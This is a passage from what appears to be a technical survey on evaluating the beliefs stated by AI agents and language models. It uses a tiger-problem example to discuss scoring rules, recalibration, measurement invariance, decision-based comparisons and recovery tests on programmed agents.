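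If the evaluator compares each agent with a reference posterior, that posterior should use only the evidence the agents had. Lee and colleagues started their replays from the simulator's full state, but the models saw only a report on that state, so even an ideal reader of the report would get some of the true probabilities wrong. Comparing models against these probabilities is fair when they read the same report, but unfair to a model that gets a shorter one.

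Effort affects a model's error because averaging more answers reduces noise. If a model's stated probability varies randomly with a standard deviation of 0.15, the noise adds 0.15² = 0.0225 to its expected squared error. Averaging five independent answers reduces this to 0.0045. Lee and colleagues requested the lowest reasoning setting each model supported, but four models had no such setting, and the researchers acknowledge that the settings did not equalise computation.

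Finally, the evaluator needs to apply the same rule for missing answers to every agent, whether an agent declined to answer or a program failed to parse the reply. Suppose agents in the tiger problem hear one sound in half the cases and two matching sounds in the other half. An agent that always reports the reference posterior has an average squared error of 0.078. A second agent does the same after two sounds but gives no answer after one. Its error is 0.029 if the evaluator drops the missing cases and 0.140 if the evaluator fills them in with 0.5, so which agent scores better depends on the rule.

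Published rules for handling unanswered questions vary. *ForecastBench* (2024) fills in 0.5 for questions built from datasets and the crowd's forecast for questions from prediction markets, so a weak forecaster could gain by skipping the market questions. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) treats an unattempted question as average performance. *Evolving with Open Worlds* (2026) subtracts the average error of all systems on each question, and so removes the effect of a system's choice of questions. By that measure the two tiger agents tie, since they do equally well on the questions they both answer.

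### Measurement invariance

Psychologists face a similar problem when they give one test to different groups of people. They call a test measurement invariant if people with the same level of a trait get the same distribution of scores whichever group they belong to. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, take the formal definition from a 1993 paper by Meredith. For a belief readout r, an agent's belief b and a kind of agent g, it becomes

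F(r | b, g) = F(r | b)

where F is the distribution of the readout. Once we know the belief, the kind of agent should make no further difference to the number.

A simple model shows how this can fail. Suppose that, apart from noise,

logit(r) = α + λ logit(b)

where logit is the log-odds. The constant α shifts every readout up or down, and λ stretches or compresses the scale. The table shows the readouts of three agents with the same beliefs:

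| Belief | Readout with α = 0, λ = 1 | Readout with α = 0, λ = 2 | Readout with α = 1, λ = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.731 |
| 0.850 | 0.850 | 0.970 | 0.939 |
| 0.970 | 0.970 | 0.999 | 0.989 |

Psychologists also use weaker forms of invariance. If λ is the same for two agents (metric invariance), we can compare how far the same evidence moves their readouts. For example, one sound adds 1.735 to the log-odds for both agents with a λ of 1. We can compare the readouts themselves only if α is also the same (scalar invariance).

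Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) measured changes of this kind in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* The models they tested read up to 16 experimental results about a biological hypothesis and stated a probability after each one. The results moved Claude Opus 5 towards the truth by 1.39 decibans on average, and Qwen3, answering without reasoning, by 4.37. For comparison, one sound in the tiger problem is worth about 7.5 decibans. Claude may have given the evidence less weight, or expressed similar changes in belief with a narrower range of numbers. The measure cancels α but not λ, so it cannot distinguish these two explanations.

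We can't assume that invariance holds between language models. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) compared pairs of models on a 44-item personality questionnaire and found that λ differed significantly for between 16 and 22 items. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) describes earlier work by Dorner and colleagues (2023), in which three language models tended to agree with both a statement and its opposite. A model with a similar tendency might give high probabilities to both "the tiger is on the left" and "the tiger is on the right". These results concern personality, so they are only indirect evidence about probabilities. Some researchers also consider strict invariance too demanding. *GYROval* (2026) points out that a widely used survey of human values fails to meet it across countries.

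Invariance is harder to test for beliefs than its definition suggests, because the evaluator does not know b. Fitting a latent belief to many answers does not solve this if the evaluator fits each model separately, because each fit then has its own scale. Invariance is also not sufficient, since a readout that always returned 0.5 would be invariant but would not measure belief.

### Scoring rules

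To score a readout, an evaluator compares the reported probability f with the outcome y, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, or with the reference posterior q. Lower is better for all four of these measures:

| Measure | Formula | What it rewards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Brier score | (f − y)² | Reporting the true probability, with a limited penalty for any one mistake |
| Log score | −ln f if the event happens, −ln(1 − f) if not | Reporting the true probability, with an unlimited penalty for confident mistakes |
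| Calibration error | Average gap between f and how often the event happens when the agent reports f | Numbers that match frequencies, even if they are uninformative |
| Divergence from the reference posterior | (f − q)², or q ln(q/f) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − f)) | Reporting what an ideal reasoner would, whatever then happens |

This Brier score counts one event. Summing the errors over both doors, as the GPT-4o experiment on the tiger problem did, doubles it.

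The Brier and log scores are both proper scoring rules, but they differ most for probabilities near 0 or 1. If an agent gives an event a probability of 0.01 and the event happens, the agent's Brier score is 0.980 and its log score is 4.6. If it had given a probability of 0.0001, its Brier score would hardly change, to 0.9998, but its log score would double to 9.2. If it had given a probability of 0, its log score would be infinite.

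*Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues, 2023) compares solar flare forecasts. The Korean Space Weather Agency had a better Brier score than Trinity College Dublin (0.184 against 0.193), but its log score was infinite.

Evaluators should not use calibration error alone, since an agent that always reports the base rate gets a perfect score of zero. The measured error also depends on how the evaluator groups similar reports, and Dimitriadis and colleagues quote a warning that this choice lets an analyst "fudge results".

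Divergence from the reference posterior removes luck. An agent that reports 0.85 after one sound in the tiger problem gets a divergence of 0 even if the sound was misleading. Its Brier score for that case is 0.7225. On average,

expected Brier score = (f − q)² + q(1 − q)

and the last term depends only on the problem. But this measure requires a known q, which usually restricts it to artificial tasks.

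### A ranking that reverses

Suppose that in a version of the tiger problem, each sound is correct 80% of the time and the agent hears one sound. The reference posterior for "left" is 0.8 in half the cases and 0.2 in the other half. Agent A always knows which side the sound came from but is overconfident, and reports 0.99 or 0.01. Agent B confuses the two sides 10% of the time but allows for this. When B thinks the sound came from the left, the tiger is on the left 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74% of the time, so B reports 0.74, and otherwise 0.26.

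A's expected Brier score is 0.8 × 0.01² + 0.2 × 0.99² = 0.196. B's is 0.74 × 0.26 = 0.192, so B does better, since lower is better. Suppose the evaluator then recalibrates both agents by replacing each report with how often the event happens after it. B's reports already match those frequencies, so its score stays at 0.192. A's reports become 0.8 and 0.2, and its score falls to 0.160, so A now does better than B.

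| | A as reported | A clipped to 0.05–0.95 | A recalibrated | B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Brier score | 0.196 | 0.183 | 0.160 | 0.192 |
| Log score | 0.929 | 0.640 | 0.500 | 0.573 |
| Calibration error | 0.19 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| Log-score divergence from the reference posterior | 0.429 | 0.140 | 0 | 0.073 |
| AUROC | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.74 |

Clipping means replacing any report beyond a limit with the limit. Evaluators often clip reports to avoid infinite log loss. Here, clipping at 0.05 and 0.95 removes almost a third of A's log loss. It also moves A ahead of B on the Brier score, though B still has the lower log loss. With limits of 0.10 and 0.90, A's log loss would fall to 0.545 and A would win on both. B's reports are within all these limits, so clipping helps only A, the overconfident agent.

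The calibration error is just as easy to change. It is 0.19 for A if the evaluator puts the high and low reports in separate groups. If the evaluator puts them all in one group, the average report and the frequency of the event are both 0.5, so the error is zero.

Real forecasts show the same reversal. Dimitriadis and colleagues split each solar flare score into a part due to miscalibration and a part due to how well the forecast distinguished flare days from other days. Without the miscalibration, Trinity College Dublin would score about 0.159 and the Korean agency 0.176, which reverses their original order.

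Igoe and colleagues trained a small open model, Ibis0, to state accurate probabilities on their biology questions. The version that reasons before answering had a Brier score of 0.207, far better than Claude Opus 5's 0.277. After recalibration, Claude was slightly ahead, at 0.200 against 0.206. The uncertainty intervals overlap, so the safe conclusion is that this version's large lead came almost entirely from how its probabilities were scaled. Another version, which outputs a score directly instead of writing a number, stayed clearly ahead at 0.171.

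### Whether to recalibrate

The case for recalibration is that many readouts have arbitrary units. A softmax over Q-values can return almost any number, depending on the temperature, and one language model's "90" may mean the same as another's "70". If A's 0.99 comes only from how the evaluator converted A's scores, penalising A for overconfidence is a mistake.

But A itself may be overconfident. The agent discussed earlier thinks the sounds in the original tiger problem are only 70% accurate, so its belief is 0.845 after two matching sounds. Recalibrating an accurate readout of that belief against the tiger's actual location would change 0.845 to 0.970 and remove the agent's false belief from the results.

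A's decisions can help show whether A is overconfident or the readout exaggerates its belief. On the last turn of the tiger problem, opening a door has a higher expected reward than listening only if the agent's belief that the door is safe exceeds 0.90. Suppose A's readout is 0.99 and A values the rewards as stated. If A opens the door, its belief is above 0.90 and A itself is overconfident. If A listens, the readout exaggerates its belief. An evaluator who wants to know what A believes should therefore adjust the scale to fit A's decisions. Adjusting it to fit outcomes instead estimates how likely the event is when A's readout is 0.99.

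Claude's probabilities for the biology hypotheses were too low on average, but Igoe and colleagues had balanced the benchmark so that half the hypotheses were true. If most such hypotheses are false in ordinary research, Claude's low numbers may reflect a reasonable belief about biology. Telling models to start from a prior of 0.5 modestly improved their calibration but made them worse at ranking the hypotheses.

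Every agent needs the same treatment, whatever the evaluator decides. After recalibration, GPT-5.6-sol has a calibration error of 0.024 by Igoe and colleagues' measure, and the direct-scoring version of Ibis0 has 0.021. Comparing GPT-5.6-sol's recalibrated score with the 0.066 reported for Ibis0 before recalibration would make GPT-5.6-sol look much better.

### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling is the most popular method of recalibration. For a yes-or-no event, it divides the log-odds of every report by one constant:

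logit(f′) = logit(f) / T

A temperature above 1 moves reports towards 0.5, and one below 1 moves them towards 0 or 1. Agent A's log-odds are ln 99 ≈ 4.60 and should be ln 4 ≈ 1.39, so a temperature of about 3.3 corrects them. Evaluators usually choose the temperature that gives the best log score on a separate set of cases with known outcomes. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) traces the idea to a 1958 test of calibration by the statistician David Cox. It shows that the method works equally well from a model's raw scores or its final probabilities, and never changes which answer the model gives the highest probability.

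Temperature scaling adjusts only one constant, so it can correct a stretched scale but not a shifted one. It always leaves a report of 0.5 at 0.5, so no temperature can correct an agent that reports 0.731 when it believes 0.5. Platt scaling can, because it adds a second constant that shifts the scale. In *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026), one model stated only a few different probabilities. Temperature scaling raised their calibration error from 0.093 to 0.144, while Platt scaling lowered it to 0.007.

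Small samples are another danger. If the most probable answer is right in every case used for fitting, the best temperature is zero, and every report becomes 0 or 1. Suppose an evaluator fits the temperature on ten cases from the original tiger problem, each with one sound. All ten sounds are right with probability 0.85¹⁰ ≈ 0.20, so about one time in five the method would turn a correct belief of 0.85 into certainty. Mattei and Loureiro suggest preventing this by never letting the method make a model more confident.

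Reports of complete certainty cause the opposite problem. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) fitted a temperature of about 47.9 to a model's stated confidence on medical questions, which squeezed the range from 0 to 1 into 0.38 to 0.62. A stated confidence of 0.9 would become 0.51. A report of exactly 1 has infinite log-odds, which no temperature can reduce, so the calculation must have replaced it with a slightly lower number, which the published range implies was about one ten-billionth below 1. The fitted temperature therefore probably depends heavily on another hidden clipping rule.

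Recalibration also carries over any errors in the reference labels. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (Tao, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes a dataset built so that some cases had one correct label with probability 0.7 and another with probability 0.3. Evaluators commonly label such cases by majority vote, which gives the more likely label a probability of 1. Temperature scaling reduced calibration error from 3.25% to 1.11% when measured against the majority labels, but increased it from 6.26% to 9.64% when measured against labels drawn with the true probabilities.

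### Comparisons that need no common scale

An evaluator can avoid choosing a scale by comparing only how well each agent ranks cases. AUROC measures this, and it stays the same under any change of scale that keeps an agent's reports in the same order. Agent A scores 0.80 and agent B scores 0.74, with or without recalibration.

Comparing agents by AUROC works only if each agent uses one scale for all the questions. If an agent reports higher numbers on biology than on history for equally strong beliefs, mixing the two subjects distorts its ranking of the statements. AUROC also doesn't measure whether a belief is strong enough to act on. An agent that reported 0.51 for every true statement and 0.50 for every false one would have a perfect AUROC, but anyone who treated its reports as probabilities would never open a door in the tiger problem.

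Feng, Qian and Tang (2025), in *Is This Predictor More Informative than Another?*, compare predictors by their usefulness for decisions. They imagine a person who takes a predictor's reports at face value and chooses the action with the highest expected payoff. Their informativeness gap from A to B is the largest amount by which A's reports could improve on B's in any decision problem:

gap(A, B) = max over decision problems of [payoff using A − payoff using B]

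The comparison is limited to problems in which the outcome changes the payoff of any action by at most 1, which keeps the gap finite. The gap from B to A is a separate number, and both gaps can be positive.

Neither of our two agents is better for every decision. If a person only has to guess the tiger's side, A is more useful, because its reports lead to the right answer 80% of the time and B's 74%. But on the last turn of the tiger problem, a person who trusts A's report of 0.99 opens a door and earns 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 100 = −12 on average, while a person who trusts B's report of 0.74 listens and earns −1. By Feng and colleagues' formula, B's largest advantage over A is 0.19, which is bigger than A's largest advantage over B, 0.06.

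Recalibrating A reduces B's largest advantage to zero, so A is at least as useful as B in every decision problem. This is because anyone with A's recalibrated reports could imitate B by switching the reported side 10% of the time. The statistician David Blackwell studied this kind of ordering in the 1950s.

### When the ordering gives no verdict

Even two perfectly calibrated agents can't always be ranked, because which one is more useful may depend on how much certainty the decision requires. Suppose the tiger is equally likely to be on either side. One agent learns its exact location in 20% of cases and reports 0.5 in the rest. Another always reports 0.7 for one side and is right 70% of the time. The second agent is better for guessing the side, since the first would be right only 60% of the time. But on the last turn of the tiger problem, someone acting on the first agent's reports would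 open a door in 20% of cases and listen in the rest, for an average reward of 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2. Someone acting on the second agent's reports would never be certain enough to open a door, and would get −1 for listening.

Feng and colleagues compared four language models on ten weather and Bitcoin events, which gave 60 pairs, and found that exact verdicts were rare. If they ignored advantages of up to 0.05, one model was at least as useful as the other in more than 80% of pairs. Raising the tolerance to 0.1 made this true of essentially all pairs, but about 40% were then too close to separate.

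In one weather task, Gemini had a better Brier score than Qwen (0.232 against 0.252) and a slightly worse calibration error (0.365 against 0.358). Gemini's largest advantage over Qwen was 0.215, and Qwen's largest advantage over Gemini was 0.082. Feng and colleagues therefore prefer Gemini, but Qwen was more useful for decisions with low thresholds, such as cancelling a picnic at a 25% chance of rain.

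They also found that recalibration can make predictions less useful. In nearly half of their cases, temperature scaling created a loss of more than 0.05 for some decision, often while reducing the calibration error. A single temperature can improve most reports and still move a few across a threshold that changes a decision.

This approach measures how useful an agent's reports are to somebody else. It does not show whether the agent acts on the probabilities it reports, so it cannot replace a test of the readout against the agent's own decisions.

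### Reporting several conventions

Since reasonable choices can reverse a ranking, an evaluator should report the result under several of them. B does better than A on the unadjusted Brier and log scores and on calibration error, while A does better on AUROC and on every score after recalibration. Clipping can put either agent ahead.

Reporting them together supports the more useful conclusion that A is better at telling the cases apart, but B's numbers are safer to use as they are. Igoe and colleagues published their scores before and after recalibration, so readers can see that Claude and the reasoning version of Ibis0 differ mainly in scale.

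A long list of conventions gives the evaluator more chances to find a flattering one or bury an unwelcome result. The evaluator can limit this by choosing the conventions before seeing the scores and giving a reason for each. A softmax with an arbitrary temperature doesn't belong on the list, and neither does a rule that treats missing replies as beliefs of 0.5. Not every new formula counts as a separate convention. For example, *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) reports that ForecastBench replaced its official score in March 2026 with an index calculated from the square root of the average score. This changes the numbers on the leaderboard but not the order of the models.

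Listing the results under each convention is better than averaging them. In *Same Text, Different Numbers*, Boustanifar and Mansouri (2026) had different language models rate the same company documents for qualities such as uncertainty and political risk. The correlation between the models' rankings averaged only 0.52. Averaging the models' ratings made the rankings for most qualities more stable, but the ratings still depended on which models were included. An average over conventions would likewise depend on which conventions were included, and it would hide the disagreements a reader needs to see to judge whether two agents differ in what they know or only in how they express it.

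## Checking a readout on agents whose beliefs are known

An evaluator rarely knows what a trained agent believes, so it is hard to tell whether a readout is right. If the evaluator programs the agent, the agent's beliefs are part of the program. In a recovery test, the evaluator applies a readout to programmed agents and checks whether it returns the beliefs built into them.

Psychologists test mathematical models of behaviour in the same way. *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data* (Wilson and Collins, 2019) describes two versions. In parameter recovery, a researcher simulates choices from a model with known settings, fits the model to those choices, and checks whether the fit returns the same settings. In model recovery, the researcher simulates choices from several models and checks whether the fitting procedure identifies the one that produced them.

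### Five agents to build

Suppose each of these agents has heard two sounds from the left in the tiger problem and has one turn left:

- The exact Bayesian agent has a belief of 0.970 that the tiger is on the left, so it opens the right door.
- The agent with a wrong prior started out giving "left" a probability of only 0.2. It updates correctly and reaches 0.889, so it listens.
- The forgetful agent remembers only the latest sound. Its belief is 0.850, and it also listens.
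- The poor planner has the correct belief and computes the correct values, but opens a door only after hearing three more sounds from one side than from the other. It listens too.
- The random agent records both sounds, ignores them, and rolls a die to choose an action. Its value estimates are all zero.

The table shows the outputs of four readouts. The softmax uses a temperature of 44.4, the value that gives the right answer after one sound. The probe is flexible and is trained separately on each agent's memory to predict the reference posterior.

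| Agent | Belief it should return | From the choice | From values, inverting the payoffs | From values, softmax | Probe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exact Bayesian | 0.970 | Above 0.90 | 0.970 | 0.911 | 0.970 |
| Wrong prior | 0.889 | 0.10 to 0.90 | 0.889 | 0.873 | 0.970 |
| Forgetful | 0.850 | 0.10 to 0.90 | 0.850 | 0.850 | 0.850 |
| Poor planner | 0.970 | 0.10 to 0.90 | 0.970 | 0.911 | 0.970 |
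| Random | None | Depends on the die | No belief fits | 0.500 | 0.970 |

Only inverting the payoffs gives the right answer for all five agents. It identifies the random agent because that agent's values for the two doors sum to 0 instead of −90. The softmax returns 0.5 for that agent, which could be mistaken for uncertainty about the doors. The probe correctly detects the evidence in the random agent's memory, but the agent does not act on it. The probe also misses the wrong prior, because its training labels are based on the correct one. The choice readout gives the wrong answer for the poor planner because it relies on the assumption that an agent with a belief above 0.90 would open a door.

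Inverting the payoffs works for this planner only because its values are correct. If the planner counted the tiger's penalty four times, it would still listen, but the inversion would return 2.25. The evaluator would know something was wrong because a probability cannot exceed 1. The softmax would return 0.9998, which would not reveal the error.

For language models, an evaluator can use a scripted agent whose replies are written by hand. This tests every part of the procedure except whether a real model reports its beliefs honestly. If the scripted agent answers "about 85 per cent" and the readout returns 0.5, the program that extracts the number is faulty. Such a test might have caught the default value that probably distorted Chattopadhayay and Halder's tiger experiment. A scripted agent that always names the more likely side would show where sampling frequency fails as a measure of belief.

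Recovery tests can also check measurement invariance, because the evaluator knows the agents' beliefs. The evaluator can build the exact Bayesian agent twice, once storing a count of the sounds and once storing the probability. A readout should return the same number for both versions, but the linear probe described earlier does not.

### Which agents researchers have recovered

*Inverse Rational Control* tested its method on a simulated agent that was given false assumptions. The agent foraged at two boxes in which food appeared and disappeared at random. In the first box, food appeared with a probability of 0.15 per step and disappeared with a probability of 0.05, but the agent assumed 0.20 and 0.10. The method recovered the agent's assumptions and rewards from its observations and actions. *Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics* (2020) reports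 similar success for agents with continuous states and actions.

Priors can be recovered too. *Autistic traits, but not schizotypy, predict increased weighting of sensory information* simulated Bayesian observers with different expectations about what they would see. The correlation between the true and recovered values was 0.90 for the prior's mean and 0.92 for its spread. But a readout that added 0.1 to every belief would also correlate perfectly with the true values, so Wilson and Collins recommend plotting the recovered values against the true ones to reveal any bias.

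Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*, fitted one model of behaviour to people, language models and an optimal agent. In their task, one of four buttons gives a red light 90% of the time and the others do so 50% of the time. The agent tries buttons for 2 to 15 rounds and then says which one is biased. The fitted model gives each button a score for this final choice:

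score = κ × remembered evidence + log ω

A softmax then turns the scores into choice probabilities. Here κ measures how strongly the evidence influences the choice, and ω is a preference for particular buttons. The memory parameter β is 0 for perfect memory, positive if the agent forgets old evidence, and negative if early evidence dominates.

For the optimal agent, the fit returned a β of −0.004, which is almost exactly right. Guiomar and colleagues then changed one setting of this fitted agent at a time. Reducing κ made only the final choices worse, while a faulty memory also made the agent worse at choosing which buttons to try. They also recovered the settings of simulated agents, but warn that β is hard to identify for agents that choose almost at random. When κ is close to zero, remembered evidence barely affects the choices, so the choices provide little information about memory.

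This model assumes that every agent starts by giving each button a 0.25 probability of being the biased one. If an agent started out thinking the first button was more likely to be biased, the log of its prior would add to the evidence in the same way as log ω, and the fit would classify that belief as a preference. For Gemini 2.5 Flash without extended reasoning, the fitted ω for the first button was 0.646, where 0.25 is neutral. The final choices alone can't show whether Gemini expected that button to be the biased one or just tended to pick it.

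Noisy actions can also look like poor learning. In simulations for *On Agentic Behavioral Modeling* (2026), researchers added random errors after the agent made its decision. When the true learning rate was above 0.5, the estimated rate depended mainly on the amount of noise and hardly on the true rate. An evaluator who tested only agents that carry out their decisions without such errors would not discover this problem.

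A readout can identify every random agent correctly and still be wrong about many of the agents it labels random. Wilson and Collins simulated five kinds of learner, one of which chose at random, playing two slot machines. Their procedure picked the model that best fitted each learner's choices, and it identified the random learner every time. But only 54% of the learners it labelled random really were, assuming all five kinds were equally common, because noisy learners of other kinds often looked random. Evaluators therefore need to know how often each diagnosis is right as well as how often each kind of agent gets the right diagnosis.

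The amount of data also matters. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *The Belief Update Gate*, studied people who reported ten times how accurate they expected an AI system to be. To test how well ten reports could distinguish between seven models, the researchers simulated 25 series from each. They correctly identified the source of 60% of the series from a model that never changed its report, but 4 to 16% of the series from each of four variants of Bayesian updating.

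### When the best-fitting model is the wrong one

Many readouts have adjustable parts that the evaluator fits separately to each agent. *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation* (Avitan and Golan, 2025) tested how much this flexibility interferes with identifying the source of the data. The study used 20 neural networks that process images, and a task in which people pick the odd one out of three pictures. A common way to compare such networks with people is to fit a linear transformation of each network's activations to human choices, then see which network predicts new choices best.

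Avitan and Golan fitted each of 20 networks to 4.5 million human judgments and adjusted it to answer as variably as people do. They then used one network at a time to generate artificial judgments, fitted every network to these judgments from scratch, and tested them all on new images. The procedure succeeded if the network that had generated the judgments predicted them best. They ran 600 simulations for each amount of data.

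When fitted to a few thousand judgments, the procedure identified the right network less than 20% of the time, where guessing would give 5%. With 100,000 judgments it succeeded less than half the time, and even with 4.2 million it stayed below 80%. When the researchers added ten more networks, the success rate levelled off near 70%. The procedure was not much better at the easier task of telling convolutional networks from transformers, succeeding 70.3% of the time.

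Making a model more flexible improves its fit but makes it harder to identify which agent produced the data. For example, each sound from the left adds 1.735 to the exact Bayesian agent's log-odds, but only 0.847 to those of an agent that believes the sounds are only 70% accurate. If the evaluator compares the two models directly, data from the first agent fits the second model badly. But if the evaluator can divide each model's log-odds by whatever temperature fits best, a temperature of about 0.49 makes the second model's predictions match the first's after every possible history. The second model then fits as well as the first, so no amount of data can show which agent produced the beliefs. Recalibrating each agent separately can erase a difference between agents in the same way.

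The networks could not imitate one another this perfectly, but the transformation moved them all towards the same human judgments. Networks were harder to recover if the transformation had to change them more or if their transformed activations varied in more dimensions. The errors were also systematic, since OpenAI's CLIP ResNet-50 was repeatedly the best predictor of judgments that other networks had generated. Giving every network the same number of adjustable weights did not help. Less flexible transformations made the networks easier to tell apart but predicted human choices less well.

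These percentages come from models of human vision and depend on which networks the researchers included. The warning still applies to probes, because a linear probe is also a flexible transformation that evaluators fit separately to each agent. As one remedy, Avitan and Golan suggest choosing cases on which the candidates disagree. In the tiger problem, two sounds from the left followed by one from the right would separate the exact agent from the forgetful one. The exact agent would assign a probability of 0.85 to the tiger being on the left, and the forgetful agent would assign 0.85 to it being on the right.

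### Choosing a temperature by simulation

Recovery tests can also set a conversion constant that an evaluator would otherwise choose arbitrarily. Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026) did this for values rather than beliefs in *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* They gave doctors and language models 50 medical dilemmas, each with two reasonable recommendations, and used the choices to estimate weights for the values of autonomy, beneficence, nonmaleficence and justice. A softmax then converted the four weights into priorities that sum to 1.

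To choose the softmax temperature, Chandak and colleagues simulated 500 decision-makers with known priorities. Some cared almost entirely about one value, and others cared about all four nearly equally. The researchers simulated 100 choices per dilemma for each decision-maker, estimated the weights, and tried 50 temperatures. A temperature of 0.262 recovered the known priorities best, with a mean error of 0.0126 on a scale from 0 to 1.

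The best temperature was 0.262 for four of the five groups of simulated decision-makers and 0.233 for the group with the most one-sided priorities. It differed because the simulation used the priorities themselves as weights, so the softmax had to return roughly the weights it was given. For four nearly equal weights, a temperature of 0.25 does this almost exactly. For a decision-maker who cares about only one value, the softmax should return 1 for that value, but it returns 0.938 at a temperature of 0.262 and 0.961 at 0.233.

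The simulated decision-makers were also much less decisive than the real models. The simulation's rules capped the probability of choosing either recommendation at 0.88, whereas the typical language model gave the same recommendation at least nine times out of ten in 82% of the dilemmas. This difference can change the readout even when priorities stay the same. Suppose a decision-maker gives one value a priority of 0.4 and the others 0.2 each. If it chooses as noisily as the simulated ones, the readout for the first value is about 0.42. If it chooses more decisively, with weights three times as large, the readout is about 0.77. Real models also respond to features of a case that the four values do not capture, so the size and direction of the actual error are unclear.

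The same problem arises when an evaluator tunes a softmax to read out beliefs, because the best temperature in the tiger problem depends on how many sounds the simulated agents have heard. The evaluator could find the best compromise temperature by running a recovery test on a mixture of agents, but the remaining errors would also show that a softmax is the wrong formula.

### Do the results carry over to trained agents?

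The main objection to recovery tests is that programmed agents are much simpler than trained ones. Wilson and Collins call successful recovery a "best-case scenario", because real behaviour probably comes from a more complicated process than any model the researcher has considered. Avitan and Golan make a similar point about their own test, in which the correct answer was always among the candidates. The agent in *Inverse Rational Control* was also the type the method assumes, a rational planner with some wrong numbers.

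An evaluator can make the test harder by building agents that break the readout's assumptions. *Automating the science of mind using agent-driven theory discovery and experimentation* (2026) tested AUTO-PSYCH, a system that searches for models of human behaviour. The researchers removed the true model from the system's starting set and measured how closely the best model it found matched the true model's predictions. The best model it found consistently came closer than the best one in the starting set. Jerpelea's planted variable is another intermediate step, because the network was trained but the evidence had a known reference posterior.

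The evaluator can also check a readout on the trained agent itself, by programming an agent with the recovered belief and comparing the two agents' behaviour. Wilson and Collins show that a model can fit a learner's choices well and still be wrong about how it learns. They simulated a learner that could not see which of three pictures was on the screen, and fitted its choices with a model of a learner that could. The model predicted these choices better than it predicted those of a learner that could see the pictures, because the blind learner's choices were less noisy. But when they ran the fitted model on the task, it learned much better than the blind learner had, which revealed the mistake.

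Success on programmed agents is therefore only weak evidence that a readout works on trained ones, but failure is much stronger evidence that it doesn't. If a readout returns the wrong belief for an agent with two possible states, perfect records and a known update rule, an evaluator has no good reason to trust it on a language model with the same fault.

The uses that a failure rules out depend on which agent the readout fails on. The probe that fails to detect an agent's wrong prior is unsuitable for finding false beliefs, but evaluators can still use it to measure forgetting.
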